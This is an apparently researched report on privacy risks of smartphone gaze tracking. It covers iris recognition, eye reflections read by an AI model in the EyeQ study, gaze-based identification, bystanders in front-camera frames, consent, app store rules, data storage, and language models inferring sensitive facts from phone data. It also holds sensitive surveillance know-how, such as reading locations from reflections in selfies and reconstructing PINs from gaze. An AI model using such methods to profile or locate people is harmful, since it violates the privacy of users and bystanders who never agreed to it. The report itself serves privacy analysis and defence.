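Melanin, the pigment in brown eyes, hides the texture of the iris in visible light but is nearly transparent in infrared. Most iris scanners therefore use infrared, and MOSIP specifies wavelengths of about 700 to 900 nanometres. In 2024, the forensic standards body OSAC proposed a guide to capturing iris images that covers the same range and excludes visible-light pictures from conventional cameras.

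Phones can nonetheless recognise irises in visible light under good conditions. Venkataswamy's team photographed 47 people with a Samsung phone, using an app that rejected pictures that failed its quality checks. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a system is set to reject the right person as often as it accepts the wrong one. A traditional program designed for infrared images had an equal error rate of 0.76% overall, 1.29% for people with dark eyes and zero for people with light eyes. A newer neural network had a rate of 0.057%.

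However, the team took the pictures with the rear camera of a phone on a tripod, with the flash on. When they ran the same network on an older collection of pictures that people had taken with phones and tablets in uncontrolled lighting, the equal error rate was 8.78%. In a search through a million people at these settings, a rate of 0.057% would produce about 570 false matches, and a rate of 8.78% nearly 88,000. A stricter setting would reduce both numbers but would miss more of the right people.

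Unlike a border gate, an app could film for hours and keep only the sharpest images. That is an advantage because, in NIST's ongoing test of iris software with 500,000 enrolled people, misses tend to occur when someone blinked, moved or looked away as the picture was taken. Dropping the worst 1% of searches cut the miss rate by almost 20%. But today's usual front cameras would still capture too few pixels unless the user held the phone very close, so casual iris recognition looks like more of a risk for the next generation of phones than for this one. Low-resolution pictures taken now will still lack detail then, even though the iris itself won't have changed.

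### What the eye reflects

The front of the eye is a small convex mirror with a radius of about 7.8 mm. The width of a reflected object is roughly:

width in the reflection = width of the object × 3.9 mm ÷ distance from the eye

A computer monitor 60 cm wide and 70 cm away forms a reflection 3.3 mm wide in the user's eye, which the 4,000-pixel camera from the iris example would capture at about 26 pixels across. The phone's own screen, 7 cm wide and 30 cm away, would span about 7 pixels, and the face of someone sitting a metre away about 5. At these sizes, software might notice a bright rectangle but could not recognise the person.

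The reflection is also faint. *GlintMarkers* (Lee, Mollyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the eye's reflectivity as under 1% and notes that the texture of the iris shows through. Researchers have recognised bystanders and other details in eye reflections, but under favourable conditions such as high-resolution photography, a flash or people only about a metre away. Infrared eye trackers often have filters that suppress visible light, so here, unusually, an ordinary colour camera can capture more private information than the specialised device.

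The screen is the easiest thing to find reflected in the eye because it is bright and close, and HiFiGaze uses its reflection to improve gaze estimates. Fingers block part of that reflection. The *EyeQ* paper describes two earlier systems that used the blocked areas, one to work out how someone was gripping the phone and the other to follow a finger hovering above it. Researchers have also identified websites from the reflections in people's glasses during video calls.

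At least one serious case has occurred outside the laboratory. In 2019, a stalker enlarged the reflections in a Japanese pop singer's eyes in selfies she had posted, identified her local train station, and found her.

EyeQ, which appeared in November 2026, automates this kind of reading. The phone finds the iris, focuses on it and takes a 48-megapixel photo about every two seconds. It sends the cropped eye image to a server, where software enlarges and sharpens it. A general-purpose AI model from Google's Gemini family then uses a series of these crops to list the likely contents of the room. The team tested EyeQ on ten people in an office, in a kitchen and outdoors on a campus, and collected 10,635 eye images.

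The best-performing model correctly classified people as indoors or outdoors in 96.4% of trials, but always choosing "indoors" would have been correct in 92.9%, because 130 of the 140 trials took place indoors.

The object results have a similar weakness. The model found the monitor in 87.5% of office trials, but it also often reported a monitor in the kitchen, where there wasn't one.

| Object | Correctly reported | Wrongly reported in the other room |
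|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 87.5% (office) | 86% (kitchen) |
| Desk | 81% (office) | 82% (kitchen) |
| Window | 100% (kitchen) | 87.5% (office) |
| Person | 18% (kitchen) | 34% (office) |

On these figures, a report of a monitor or a desk is almost no evidence that one is there, and a report of a person is slightly worse than useless. The EyeQ team checked the errors by hand and found that about two-thirds came from something real that the model had misnamed, such as an open fridge that it took for a monitor. So the eye images contained more information than the model could interpret. In the best single trial, a different Gemini model named seven of the twelve listed objects with no mistakes, including a picture of a cat on a screen.

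The model did much better when it was given the type of place the person was in. False reports of a monitor in the kitchen fell from 86% to 2% of trials, and correct reports of the tap rose from 2% to 56%. A phone could often work out the setting from its location and other sensors. However, the model could have guessed that a kitchen has a tap. The researchers reply that it never reported forks or grass, which would have been just as easy to guess. That is a fair point, but a more convincing test would be to label the office as a kitchen and count how often the model reported a tap there.

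EyeQ's biggest limitation for phone users is that it used the rear camera, with a small mirrored display attached so that participants had a screen to look at. The team first tried the phone's 12-megapixel front camera and found it insufficient, roughly as the pixel calculation would suggest. They also excluded people who wear glasses and asked participants to move a little more slowly than usual. Results were better at 20 cm than at 40 cm.

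Dark eyes make the iris harder to recognise in visible light, but they may make reflections easier to read by providing a darker background. Of EyeQ's 15 best trials, 14 came from people with dark eyes. The average difference between dark and light eyes was not statistically significant, but each group had only five people.

### Can eye movements identify someone without a picture?

Most apps identify their users by login. Identification from gaze data matters more when a company removes names and pictures from its records and calls the rest anonymous, or when a family shares a tablet.

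Eye movements differ between people, and the classifier in Greene, Liu and Wolfe's Yarbus experiment could tell viewers apart better than chance. Modern systems work like face recognition, using a neural network to turn a stretch of gaze data into a template.

Khan and colleagues tested one such network on three sets of recordings. The equal error rate was 8.8% for 322 people recorded with a laboratory infrared tracker, and 7.3% and 6.7% for groups of 407 and 96 people recorded in virtual-reality headsets. The 96-person set included pupil size as well as where people looked.

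These rates are much worse than those for a good face photograph. Suppose a company has gaze templates for 10,000 people and wants to find out who produced an unnamed recording. With an error rate of 8.8%, the search would return around 880 wrong people and would miss the right person about 9% of the time. That is too many wrong matches to identify anybody by gaze alone. But if the company also knows the person's town and phone model, only a few candidates may remain. Telling apart the four members of a household would be easier still.

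Khan's team also showed that the templates reveal a person's sex. Their best classifier was right 77.8% of the time on the laboratory recordings and about 66% on both sets of headset recordings. Always guessing the larger group would have been right 53% to 57% of the time, so the headset results are fairly weak.

None of these recordings came from a phone's camera, and phone data probably differs from them a lot, because a phone mostly misses the speed and shape of each saccade. It can still record slower habits, such as how long someone's fixations last and how widely they look around a page, and these may be distinctive enough to tell a few people apart.

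EyeVeri, a 2016 system, used a phone's front camera to lock out anyone whose eye movements didn't match the owner's. Other researchers have used a phone camera to tell people apart as their eyes followed a moving target. Both tasks are easier than picking a stranger out of thousands during normal phone use, and nobody seems to have published a large test of that with gaze data from phones.

*Where Do You Look When Unlocking Your Phone?* (Abdrabou, Omelina and colleagues, 2024) contains the most realistic recordings. Twenty-one people installed an Android app that ran in the background for 24 hours and estimated their gaze through the front camera each time they unlocked their phone. They unlocked their phones about 38 times on average, and each unlock gave roughly 60 gaze positions. The researchers propose using such data to identify the phone's owner, but they did not test this. They compared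 average behaviour under different conditions and found, for example, that people looked at the screen more in private places than in public.

It is also unclear how often the camera captured enough of the face. The average across all 21 participants is about 36% of the time when calculated from the paper's figures by age group, but about 11% when calculated from its figures by gender. At least one of these must be wrong, since both cover the same people.

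More worryingly, the study found that people's gaze tended to follow their finger when they entered a PIN, pattern or password, so someone with the gaze data might be able to reconstruct the code. The keys on a phone's number pad are around 2 cm apart, and the app used no calibration, so a single recording would often point to the wrong key. But a steady error moves the whole path without changing its shape, and averaging 38 recordings a day would remove much of the random scatter. A thief might then have a short list of codes to try. Abdrabou and colleagues did not collect the real codes, so they could not check how often such a guess would be right.

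## What does the front camera capture about bystanders?

The front camera also films people near the user, such as the passenger in the next seat or a child at the kitchen table. Unlike the user, they did not choose to install the gaze-tracking app.

### Why bystanders end up in the picture

Front cameras have wide lenses so that groups fit into selfies and callers stay in view when they move. The angle of view varies a lot. *PrivacyScout* (Bâce, Saad and colleagues, 2022), a study of people who read other people's screens, used an LG phone with a 77-degree front camera and mentions a Samsung phone with a 123-degree one. The user's head hides only part of the background. At 30 cm, a 90-degree lens takes in a strip 60 cm wide, so a face 15 cm wide fills a quarter of it, and much of the rest shows whatever is behind the user.

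Cropping the picture to the user's face would remove most bystanders, but to find that face, the software first has to search the whole frame and mark every face it detects. The eye-contact software that Bâce and colleagues described in 2019 then keeps only the largest face, on the assumption that only one person uses the phone at a time.

Choosing the largest face usually picks the right person, because a face 60 cm away looks half as wide as one at 30 cm. But the software doesn't check whether that face is the owner's. In everyday use the owner's face is often partly or wholly out of view, and a friend on the same sofa may then have the largest face in the frame. The app would record the friend's gaze as the owner's and, if it saved the frame, would also keep a picture of the friend.

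### What a face two metres away reveals

The calculation for the iris also works for faces further away. At 2 m, a 90-degree lens covers a width of 4 m (2 × 2 × tan 45°). A frame 4,000 pixels wide therefore has about one pixel per millimetre, so a face 15 cm wide spans about 150 pixels and an iris about 12. The table gives the figures for other distances, and for the much smaller frames that a gaze app might use to save power.

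| Distance | Width covered | Face, 4,000-pixel frame | Iris, 4,000-pixel frame | Face, 640-pixel frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1 m | 600 pixels | 47 pixels | 96 pixels |
| 1 m | 2 m | 300 pixels | 23 pixels | 48 pixels |
| 2 m | 4 m | 150 pixels | 12 pixels | 24 pixels |
| 5 m | 10 m | 60 pixels | 5 pixels | 10 pixels |

In good light, 150 pixels is enough for face recognition. The picture would also show the person's expression and clothes, and that they were with the phone's owner. An app that computed face templates could learn who its users spend time with, and some of those people probably have accounts of their own.

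Iris recognition does not work on bystanders, because even at half a metre the iris spans far fewer than the 128 pixels that commercial iris software needs.

A bystander's gaze direction can be estimated only roughly. The 2019 eye-contact software had an average error of 5.3 degrees on pictures from a collection it had not trained on. At 2 m, that is about 19 cm, so the software could detect that a bystander was looking towards the phone but not whether they were looking at the screen or at the hand holding it. The true error would probably be larger, since the people in those pictures were much closer to the camera. Inferring a bystander's interests or personality from gaze therefore looks unrealistic, and the app also has no information about what they are looking at. The main risk to bystanders comes from the pictures of their faces.

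A smaller frame greatly reduces that risk. In a frame 640 pixels wide, a face 2 m away is a blur 24 pixels across, although someone sitting beside the user may still be recognisable.

### Cameras that look for onlookers

Some researchers want to deliberately use the camera to detect bystanders. People read each other's screens on trains and in lifts, which security researchers call shoulder surfing. A phone that detected this could hide the message or warn its owner.

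Two Google researchers, Hee Jung Ryu and Florian Schroff, demonstrated such a system in 2017. Their abstract, *Electronic Screen Protector with Efficient and Robust Mobile Vision*, describes software that finds the faces in view, identifies them and checks where they are looking. Finding the faces takes 115 milliseconds per frame. Each face then needs 47 milliseconds for recognition and 2 for gaze. With five people in view, and one step at a time, a frame would take:

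115 + 5 × (47 + 2) = 360 milliseconds

So the phone could check everyone in a small group nearly three times a second. According to The Independent's *New app catches strangers that stare at your phone screen* (2017), when the app detects a stranger looking at the screen, it interrupts the user and shows live footage of the stranger, with a red box around the head and rainbow vomit streaming from the mouth.

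A warning is useful only if the stranger can read something on the screen. In the PrivacyScout study, Bâce and colleagues tested this by asking 16 people to stand 0.5 to 2 m from a phone, either straight in front of it or 30 or 60 degrees to the side, and report what they could see. Averaged over all positions, they read all the names in a short text 58% of the time and correctly counted the people in a photograph 96% of the time. Their reports of four-digit PINs needed less than one correction on average, and neither distance nor angle made a significant difference. The conditions favored the observer, because no head or hand blocked the view.

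Onlookers could see the phone much better than its front camera could capture them. Face-detection software found a face in 67 of 168 pictures (40%) from the phone's camera, compared with 142 of 192 (74%) from a 170-degree action camera mounted on top. The phone's camera worked reliably only for people straight in front of it, where the user's head would normally block the view, and fairly well for people half a metre away at 30 degrees. A screen guard that worked properly would need a wider lens, which would also film more people who have no interest in the screen.

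The team also trained software to predict from the onlooker's face how much they could read, on a scale from 0 to 3 for text. Its average error was 0.56, compared with 0.74 for always predicting the maximum. When the researchers excluded training pictures taken from straight ahead, where the user's head would be, the error for text rose to 0.69. For photographs, scored from 0 to 4, it rose from 0.41 to 0.56, the same as always predicting the maximum.

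Bâce and colleagues conclude that it is possible to tell bystanders from shoulder surfers. Their experiment doesn't quite support this, because everyone in it was trying to read the screen. It shows that software can estimate what a person in a given spot could read, but not that it can tell someone reading over the user's shoulder from someone who happens to be facing the screen.

A screen guard protects its user's privacy at the expense of bystanders' privacy, because it analyses the faces of everyone nearby. Someone dozing in the next seat has stronger grounds to object than someone reading the user's messages, but the camera has to examine both of them to find out which one is looking.

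Onlookers are often friends, relatives or children who glance over out of boredom or curiosity. Bâce and colleagues cite research in which users preferred to deal with them discreetly, because an obvious reaction can damage the relationship. Users would therefore most like a system that monitors the people around them without those people knowing.

A guard against onlookers could work with much less information than Google's demonstration used. It only needs to detect whether someone may be looking at the screen, so it can delete each frame immediately and never show the stranger's picture. It may not need much analysis of the eyes either. In the PrivacyScout test with photographs, the position of the onlooker's face in the frame predicted the risk almost as well as their gaze direction did, with errors of 0.42 and 0.41 respectively. People can also protect their screens without a camera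 by buying a plastic filter that darkens the display when viewed from the side.

### What people think about it

Only one study seems to have asked people how they feel about gaze tracking on phones both as users and as bystanders. For *Investigating Privacy Perceptions and Subjective Acceptance of Eye Tracking*, Alsakar, Abdrabou and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 people aged 20 to 35 and invited them one at a time to a university campus. The researchers did not mention privacy in the invitation, to avoid influencing the participants. Each participant used Hawkeye for about two minutes. This iPhone app highlights whatever the user looks at and selects it when they smile, blink or hold their gaze.

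The researchers then interviewed the participants and asked them to rate six feelings, such as stress and scepticism, from 1 (very positive) to 5 (very negative). They rated each feeling twice, once as a user of gaze tracking and once as a bystander near someone using it. After watching a short video, based partly on the review by Kröger and colleagues, about the personal information that eye movements can reveal, they answered the same questions again.

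Four of the twelve ratings changed by a statistically significant amount. The *p* value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the video had no effect.

| Feeling | Role | Median before | Median after | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scepticism | User | 2 | 4 | 0.009 |
| Stress | User | 2 | 3 | 0.026 |
| Unsureness | User | 3 | 3 | 0.018 |
| Unsureness | Bystander | 2 | 3 | 0.039 |

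The median for users' unsureness stayed at 3, but the test compares each person's two answers, which can shift without changing the median. After the video, participants were also significantly more sceptical as users than as bystanders, with medians of 4 and 3.

None of the four changes passes the strictest common correction for twelve comparisons, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by twelve to give about 0.004. That correction may be too harsh. Chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result in twelve on average, and there were four, although ratings from the same 17 people tend to be correlated. The video probably made people warier as users. The evidence that it affected them as bystanders is weak, since it is a single result with *p* = 0.039.

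The design also makes the effect of the video hard to interpret. Participants heard about the risks, had little reason to doubt them, and then immediately answered the same questions they had answered a few minutes earlier. Most people can guess what a researcher expects at that point. No comparison group watched a neutral video, or one explaining that many of these inferences come from laboratory equipment and have never worked on a phone. So the study measures how people react to a warning, and a more accurate warning might have produced a smaller reaction.

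The interviews are more informative than the ratings. Ten of the 17 participants had raised privacy concerns as users before the video. Afterwards, all 17 said their trust would depend on developers being open about what they collect, compared with three before. Even so, eight remained inclined to use the feature because so much of their data is on the internet anyway, and five liked the idea of sharing gaze data for purposes such as health tracking.

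Participants showed little concern about their own privacy as bystanders. Alsakar and colleagues coded 11 of them as unaware of any risk to bystanders before the video and 15 after it. The video dealt with the phone user's eyes, so it may have strengthened the impression that nobody else was affected. The codes also count what people happened to say in an interview, so the increase is unlikely to mean that four people forgot a risk they had known about. Six participants said they felt sorry for users who didn't know about the risks. One explained that, as a bystander, "I'm not the one who's information are taken."

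That participant was right about apps that keep only the user's gaze data, since these keep almost no information about anyone else, but wrong about apps that store camera frames. A bystander can't tell which kind of app is running. Two participants objected that apps ask users for consent but not bystanders, four worried about how much the camera captures, and three said they would try to stay out of its view.

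Before the video, five participants worried instead that their own eyes might control someone else's phone. One imagined disrupting the page her mother was reading by walking past. This could happen with software that follows the largest face in view.

Alsakar and colleagues acknowledge that participants only imagined being bystanders, after trying the app as users. People who have just enjoyed using a new app may well be more forgiving than people who discover that a stranger's phone has been filming them.

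A larger survey of attitudes to eye tracking covers only the user's side. Steil, Hagestedt and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy*, questioned 124 people from 29 countries, mainly with virtual-reality headsets in mind. About 80% were concerned about eye tracking and privacy, compared with 53% for virtual reality itself. Their willingness to share eye-tracking data depended heavily on the purpose and the recipient:

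| Sharing eye-tracking data ... | Agreed |
|---|---|
| to detect diseases such as dementia early | 81% |
| with a research institute | 81% |
| with a government health authority | 55% |
| with a recognised international company | 23% |
| to identify interests for shopping advice or adverts | 19% |
| with a private company in a foreign country | 9% |

The respondents were not typical. Two-thirds had a master's degree or a PhD, about a third were scientists or researchers, and the invitation named the topic, which would have attracted people who already cared about it. This probably partly explains the 81% for research institutes. But the differences between rows are less likely to come from who responded, and they matter for bystanders, who don't know who is collecting the data or why. Willingness to share also depended on place. Only 27% would share data collected in public places such as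 stations and parks, where bystanders are most likely to be strangers.

*The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (2025), a study of Americans and Germans, raises the possibility that people in earlier surveys seemed comfortable with eye tracking because they didn't know what it can reveal. The study asked about specific attributes that eye movements can reveal, and participants were no more worried about augmented-reality glasses than about phones, although earlier work had found glasses more worrying. The researchers suggest that people may now expect much the same sensors in both.

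*Mind the Gap* (2026) surveyed people who wear camera glasses and people who encounter them, using separate questionnaires and six scenarios that varied the place and whether the other person was a stranger. The survey would be fairly easy to adapt to phones, and bystanders would not have to answer as both user and bystander, as Alsakar's did.

### Why asking for consent doesn't work

An app asks for camera permission on the screen, where only the user is meant to see the request, and the user can't consent for everyone else in a railway carriage. The other passengers have no reason to object, because someone using gaze tracking looks like anyone else staring at a phone. Seven of Alsakar's participants made this point before the video, and some found it reassuring. The law may give bystanders rights over pictures of themselves, but they can't use those rights if they don't know the pictures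 exist.

Even if a phone could ask everyone nearby for consent, doing so would create another privacy problem. To respect someone's refusal the next day, the phone would have to recognise that person, so it would need to keep a template of their face.

Asking for consent also puts a large burden on bystanders, such as other passengers on a bus. *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* concludes that relying only on users to protect their own privacy is unrealistic. Bystanders have even less information than users and no settings to change.

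### Remedies

The most promising way to protect bystanders is to discard their faces immediately. Gaze estimation doesn't need them, so the software can crop each frame to the user's eyes and delete the rest without affecting the estimate. Bystanders would then appear, if at all, only as tiny reflections in the user's eyes.

The software would need a better rule than keeping the largest face, and a minimum size would help. With a 90-degree lens and a 4,000-pixel frame, an adult's face is 1,000 pixels wide at 30 cm, 500 at 60 cm and 300 at 1 m. If the software ignored faces narrower than 500 pixels, it would no longer mistake someone across the table for the user. It would still accept a friend who leans in to see a photo, and it would reject a user who holds the phone at arm's length.

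A greater weakness is that bystanders have to trust the app. An app that receives the full frame can keep it, and nobody in the picture would notice. The protection would be much stronger if the phone's operating system cropped the frame and gave the app only the eye images or, better still, only the gaze positions.

Narrowing the frame is cruder but doesn't depend on detecting faces correctly. A 50-degree view is 28 cm wide at a distance of 30 cm, which fits a face with about 6 cm to spare on each side. At 2 m it is 1.9 m wide instead of 4 m, which cuts out about half the width of the background. Anyone directly behind the user would stay in the picture. Developers would be reluctant to narrow the frame because the user would drop out of view more often, and the eyes are already out of view about half the time in everyday use.

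With a visible signal, such as a light on the outside of the phone, bystanders would at least know that the camera was on. The green dot on today's iPhones and Android phones is on the screen, where the user sees it. In small tests of headset designs, Bukhari, Sajid and colleagues (2025) found that people gave purely visual signals low ratings for situations in which a bystander can't easily notice them. Participants preferred signals that used more than one sense when privacy was at stake. Such signals seem hard to use on phones, because constant beeping in a train carriage would be too annoying and people would soon ignore the lights. A light also can't show whether the phone is deleting the frames or saving them, which is what a bystander most needs to know.

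Bystanders could instead send a signal to the camera. *BLINDSPOT* (2025) proposes three ways for them to state a privacy preference. One needs no equipment, one uses a cheap light-emitting device, and one uses a more expensive radio tag. The camera device applies the preference before it stores or transmits the video. The researchers also consider what happens if someone between the bystander and the camera signals a different preference, which could happen by accident in a crowd.

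This would suit people who feel strongly about being filmed and are willing to make an effort, but it would do little for the 15 participants whom Alsakar and colleagues coded as unaware, because people don't opt out of something they haven't noticed. Protecting everyone by default would be better. Alsakar and colleagues cite a study of camera drones in which automatic face blurring was the most popular safeguard among both pilots and the people below. A gaze app would work just as well if the phone blurred everyone except the user before the app received the picture, but a screen guard would have to run before the blurring, inside the operating system.

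## Which apps and companies can get the data, and who keeps it?

The data a company can collect depends mostly on whether the operating system, an app or a server turns the camera images into gaze estimates. An app can keep the faces of everyone in the camera frames if it receives those frames, but not if it receives only a screen position. The table lists the main routes the data can take.

| Route | What the recipient can get | What the user is asked or shown |
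|---|---|---|
| Gaze feature built into the phone | Button presses made by eye | A setting to turn on, then calibration dots |
| App with its own gaze model | Camera frames and any gaze data it computes | Camera permission |
| Apple's face-tracking tools | Camera frames, eye direction and facial expression | Camera permission |
| Another company's code inside an app | Anything the app itself can access | The app's own prompt and any notice about sharing |
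| Online gaze service | Pictures or video of the face | Camera permission and any notice about sharing |

### Gaze features built into the phone

Apple (2024) announced Eye Tracking, which lets people with physical disabilities control an iPhone or iPad with their eyes. Each time they turn the feature on, they calibrate it by following a dot around the screen. They can then press a button by looking at it for a moment. Apple says that all the data used for setup and control stay on the device and that the company does not receive them.

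That promise doesn't mention other apps on the phone. For its Vision Pro headset, Apple is more explicit, promising in *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025) that apps, websites and Apple itself receive no eye input. The difference may only be in the wording, since a press release is not a technical specification. iMotions, which sells eye-tracking systems to researchers, describes the iPhone feature as designed mainly for interaction and not for exporting data.

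An app has to receive the user's button presses to respond to them. If the user presses a button by eye, the press also shows where they were looking at that moment. But these presses don't give the app a continuous gaze log, so they don't show which posts the user looked at without pressing anything.

Google's closest equivalents on Android are coarser and don't need to work out which point on the screen someone is looking at. Camera Switches, from 2021, lets people control a phone with facial gestures, including looking left, right or up. Look to Speak, from 2020, lets people choose phrases for the phone to read aloud by looking in the same three directions.

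### Apps that run their own gaze model

An app with camera permission can estimate gaze without these features by running its own neural network. Google's 2020 network was small enough to run on a phone, and the Android app in the unlocking study by Abdrabou's team estimated gaze in the background for a whole day.

The operating system controls the camera permission prompt. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, explain how this prompt differs between Android and iPhone. Android lets the user refuse, allow access once or allow it from then on. Its prompt names the camera but not the reason for using it, and developers don't have to give one at that point. On an iPhone, the developer must supply a reason, which appears in the prompt. On its *App Review* page, Apple asks developers for a clear and complete explanation, preferably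 with an example.

Camera permission gives an app access to the camera, whatever it does with the images. Someone who years ago let a social media app use the camera for video calls would see no new system prompt if an update added gaze estimation. Radway and colleagues list the permissions of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and WhatsApp on Google's app store, and all five include the camera. These apps would not need a new kind of permission to estimate gaze, though this is no evidence that any of them does. The green dot that appears when the camera is on would reveal covert tracking in a news app, but not during a video call.

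The app stores' rules are stricter than the prompts. Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, as of April 2026 (they were revised in June), require consent for collecting data about users even if the data are anonymous. Developers may only request data relevant to the app's main function. They may not reuse data for a new purpose without further consent, unless the law explicitly allows it, and they may not secretly build profiles of users. An app that obtained camera access for video calls and used it to study its users' interests would break several of these rules. Apple also threatens to expel developers whose apps secretly discover passwords.

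Google requires developers to declare what data they collect, how they use it and whether it leaves the phone, and shows the declaration on the app's store page. For some years, its policy has also barred developers from selling sensitive data, which includes camera data.

However, neither company can see what happens on a developer's servers. Google reviews the declarations but tells developers that only they have the information needed to complete them. According to Gizmodo, when the iPhone X was new, Apple did not fully review apps' code and relied on spot checks and user reports to find apps that misused face data. The rules probably deter companies that would lose a lot if Apple or Google removed their app, but users can't tell from an app's approval whether its maker has deleted their pictures.

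### Apple's face-tracking tools

Developers can get gaze data from ARKit, Apple's toolkit for augmented reality, without building their own gaze model. ARKit tracks faces so that apps can add virtual make-up or animate a cartoon character. According to Apple's *ARFaceAnchor* documentation, it gives the app the position and orientation of each eye, a three-dimensional model of the face, and numbers that describe the facial expression. It also estimates the point the eyes are focused on, relative to the face, according to Apple's *lookAtPoint* page.

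To turn this into a screen position, an app also needs the position of the face relative to the phone, which ARKit supplies. It then extends the line of sight until it meets the screen:

screen point = eye position + distance along the line of sight × gaze direction

Apple gives no accuracy figure on the *lookAtPoint* page, so a developer would have to measure it.

ARKit gives apps more than gaze data. Each update also includes the camera image, Apple explained in a talk for developers. ARKit can follow several faces at once, so an app could receive the eye direction of a bystander. Older iPhones needed a special depth camera for face tracking, but newer ones only need Apple's chip for running neural networks, according to Unity, which makes software for game developers.

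Google's ARCore reports less about the face than Apple's ARKit. Unity describes ARCore as giving the position of parts of the face, such as an eyebrow, and lists expression values as a feature of ARKit only. But Google also publishes MediaPipe, a free library that can locate the irises in an ordinary picture, which gives Android developers a good starting point for estimating eye direction.

Apple's guidelines prohibit using data from "depth and/or facial mapping tools", such as ARKit and the camera interfaces, for advertising, marketing or data mining. Apple's contract with developers went further when the iPhone X came out. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, developers needed clear consent before collecting or storing face data, could do so only for a genuine feature of the app, and could not sell the data to data brokers.

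The advertising ban seems to cover gaze data from ARKit and, less clearly, gaze data that a developer's own network computes from ordinary video. The mention of camera interfaces suggests that it covers both, but a developer could argue that estimating a screen position is not "facial mapping". If the ban does not apply, the guidelines let apps share the data with outside companies to serve advertising, with users' consent.

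### Other companies' code

Many apps contain code from other companies for showing advertisements, counting visitors or recognising faces. This code runs as part of the app and shares its permissions. Someone who lets a game use the camera may not realise that a second company's code can read the same frames.

VisionLabs' *Face Engine SDK 5.33.0*, a package for face analysis, includes a gaze estimation function that takes a picture of a face and returns the angles of the eyes, and another that processes many frames at once. VisionLabs doesn't necessarily receive the pictures, because a package can do all its work on the phone, but the user has no easy way to tell whether it does.

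Apple holds developers responsible for outside code in their apps. An app's privacy policy must confirm that any company receiving user data will protect it equally well. Developers must also disclose where they will send personal data, including to another company's AI, and get explicit permission before sending it. The disclosure requirement dates from November 2025, according to Sifaoui (2025) in *Apple updates App Store rules*. Apps meant mainly for children should not contain outside analytics or advertising, with limited exceptions.

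Once a company outside the app has users' data, it can sell the data or have the data stolen, as has happened with location data. Radway and colleagues describe the case of Gravy Analytics, a data broker that the US Federal Trade Commission sanctioned in 2024 for collecting and selling people's locations without their consent. The data came from about a billion devices and included visits to medical offices and places of worship. In 2025, hackers stole terabytes of location data from the company, which most of the people affected had probably never heard of. The stolen data came from thousands of apps, including Tinder and Candy Crush.

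### Online gaze services

A gaze service can also run on a company's servers. The app or website sends camera frames, and the service returns where on the screen the user is looking. This lets the company use a larger model than a phone could run and keep the model secret. It is also the worst arrangement for privacy, because the company receives a picture of the user's face, and perhaps of people nearby. PrivateGaze, which was built for this kind of service, disguises the face before upload.

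The pictures may pass through more than one company. The EyeQ experiment, for example, used a Google model to interpret them. If a commercial service were built the same way, at least two organisations would handle the pictures, each with its own policy on how long to keep them.

The camera prompt doesn't show whether frames leave the phone. Apple's rule about outside AI should make an app's developer ask separately before sending frames to it, but a website opened in a browser never goes through app review. One rough check is to switch on flight mode after the page or app has loaded. If gaze tracking stops, it probably needs a server. If it continues, the phone is processing the frames itself, although the app could still upload them later.

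### Why storage matters

Gaze software needs each frame for only a fraction of a second, but developers have reasons to keep some frames, such as calibration. Of the two thumb-cursor systems from 2025, the one by Liu's team retrains its network on camera frames, so it has to keep them until retraining is finished. The other, GazeSwipe, corrects its estimates using stored offsets and head angles, so it could delete every frame immediately. Users of both systems would see much the same cursor.

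Training is a stronger reason to keep pictures, because a company that wants a better model needs examples from many people in many rooms. Taps provide these cheaply. Suppose an app saves a 10-kilobyte picture of the eyes at each tap and its user taps 500 times a day. Then:

storage per year = 10 kilobytes × 500 × 365 ≈ 1.8 gigabytes

At ordinary cloud prices, storing that much costs less than a dollar a year per user, so cost alone is unlikely to make a company delete the pictures.

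A company can reanalyze stored pictures when it has a better model. If today's model can only identify which post someone was looking at, a later one might identify the paragraph, as long as the company also kept a record of the screen. The company could also look for things that nobody was trying to measure when the user consented, such as signs of illness. The error check in EyeQ suggests that reanalysis is realistic for reflections, since a better model might correctly name the objects that EyeQ's model misnamed.

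A new method could search old gaze data for a pattern of fixations linked to a disease. But later models can't recover detail the camera never captured, such as the texture of an iris 15 pixels wide. Software that enlarges the picture may invent a plausible texture instead.

If a company has already trained a model on someone's pictures, or added conclusions drawn from the pictures to that person's profile, deleting the pictures doesn't undo that. Apple requires privacy policies to explain how long a company keeps data and how users can request deletion, but its guidelines set no maximum period. The law may set one.

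The misuse that Radway and colleagues describe involves locations and lists of people with particular medical conditions, not gaze data or eye images. That is little reassurance, because a company could keep eye images for years without outsiders noticing. Researchers have also done little to look for such misuse, even on the Vision Pro, which relies on eye tracking for its basic controls. Berrezueta-Guzman, Koshelev and colleagues (2026), in *Apple Vision Pro*, reviewed 104 papers about the headset and classified 68 as mainly about its benefits, two as mainly about ethical or social harm, and most of the rest as mixed. They conclude that there isn't enough published evidence to tell whether the problems with its gaze-privacy design come from unfinished engineering or a deliberate choice.

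### What ordinary permissions already reveal

An app would receive gaze data along with everything else it collects, and language models have made it much easier to draw conclusions from the combined data. Radway and colleagues tested this with Priva-See, an app that 465 people in the United States installed on their own phones. It used no gaze data or live camera images. Participants gave it access to their contacts, calendar, current location and at least ten photos, and iPhone users also shared their reminders. The app uploaded ten photos and up to 5,000 contacts and 5,000 calendar entries to a university server. Two freely available language models from 2024 ran there and generated guesses about sensitive facts about the person, and a further step selected the five guesses most likely to be sensitive, specific and correct. This took less than three minutes on average.

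Participants rated 48.8% of the guesses as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate, and 30.9% as inaccurate to some degree. The most common subjects were location (24.7%) and finances (17.4%), while 8.5% of the guesses concerned medical conditions and 2.6% mental health. The model correctly inferred attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from an entry in one person's calendar celebrating two months on Concerta. Some guesses concerned other people who had not consented, such as a participant's pregnant sister-in-law.

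Radway and colleagues compare the 48.8% with an earlier finding that data brokers were right about people's age group and gender only 24.4% of the time. The comparison isn't very informative, because the brokers had to answer a fixed question about everyone, whereas Priva-See could choose what to guess and skip anything uncertain. In addition, nearly a quarter of its guesses were about "you or someone close to you", which is easier to get right. A better baseline would be to show participants guesses made for somebody else and see how many they accepted.

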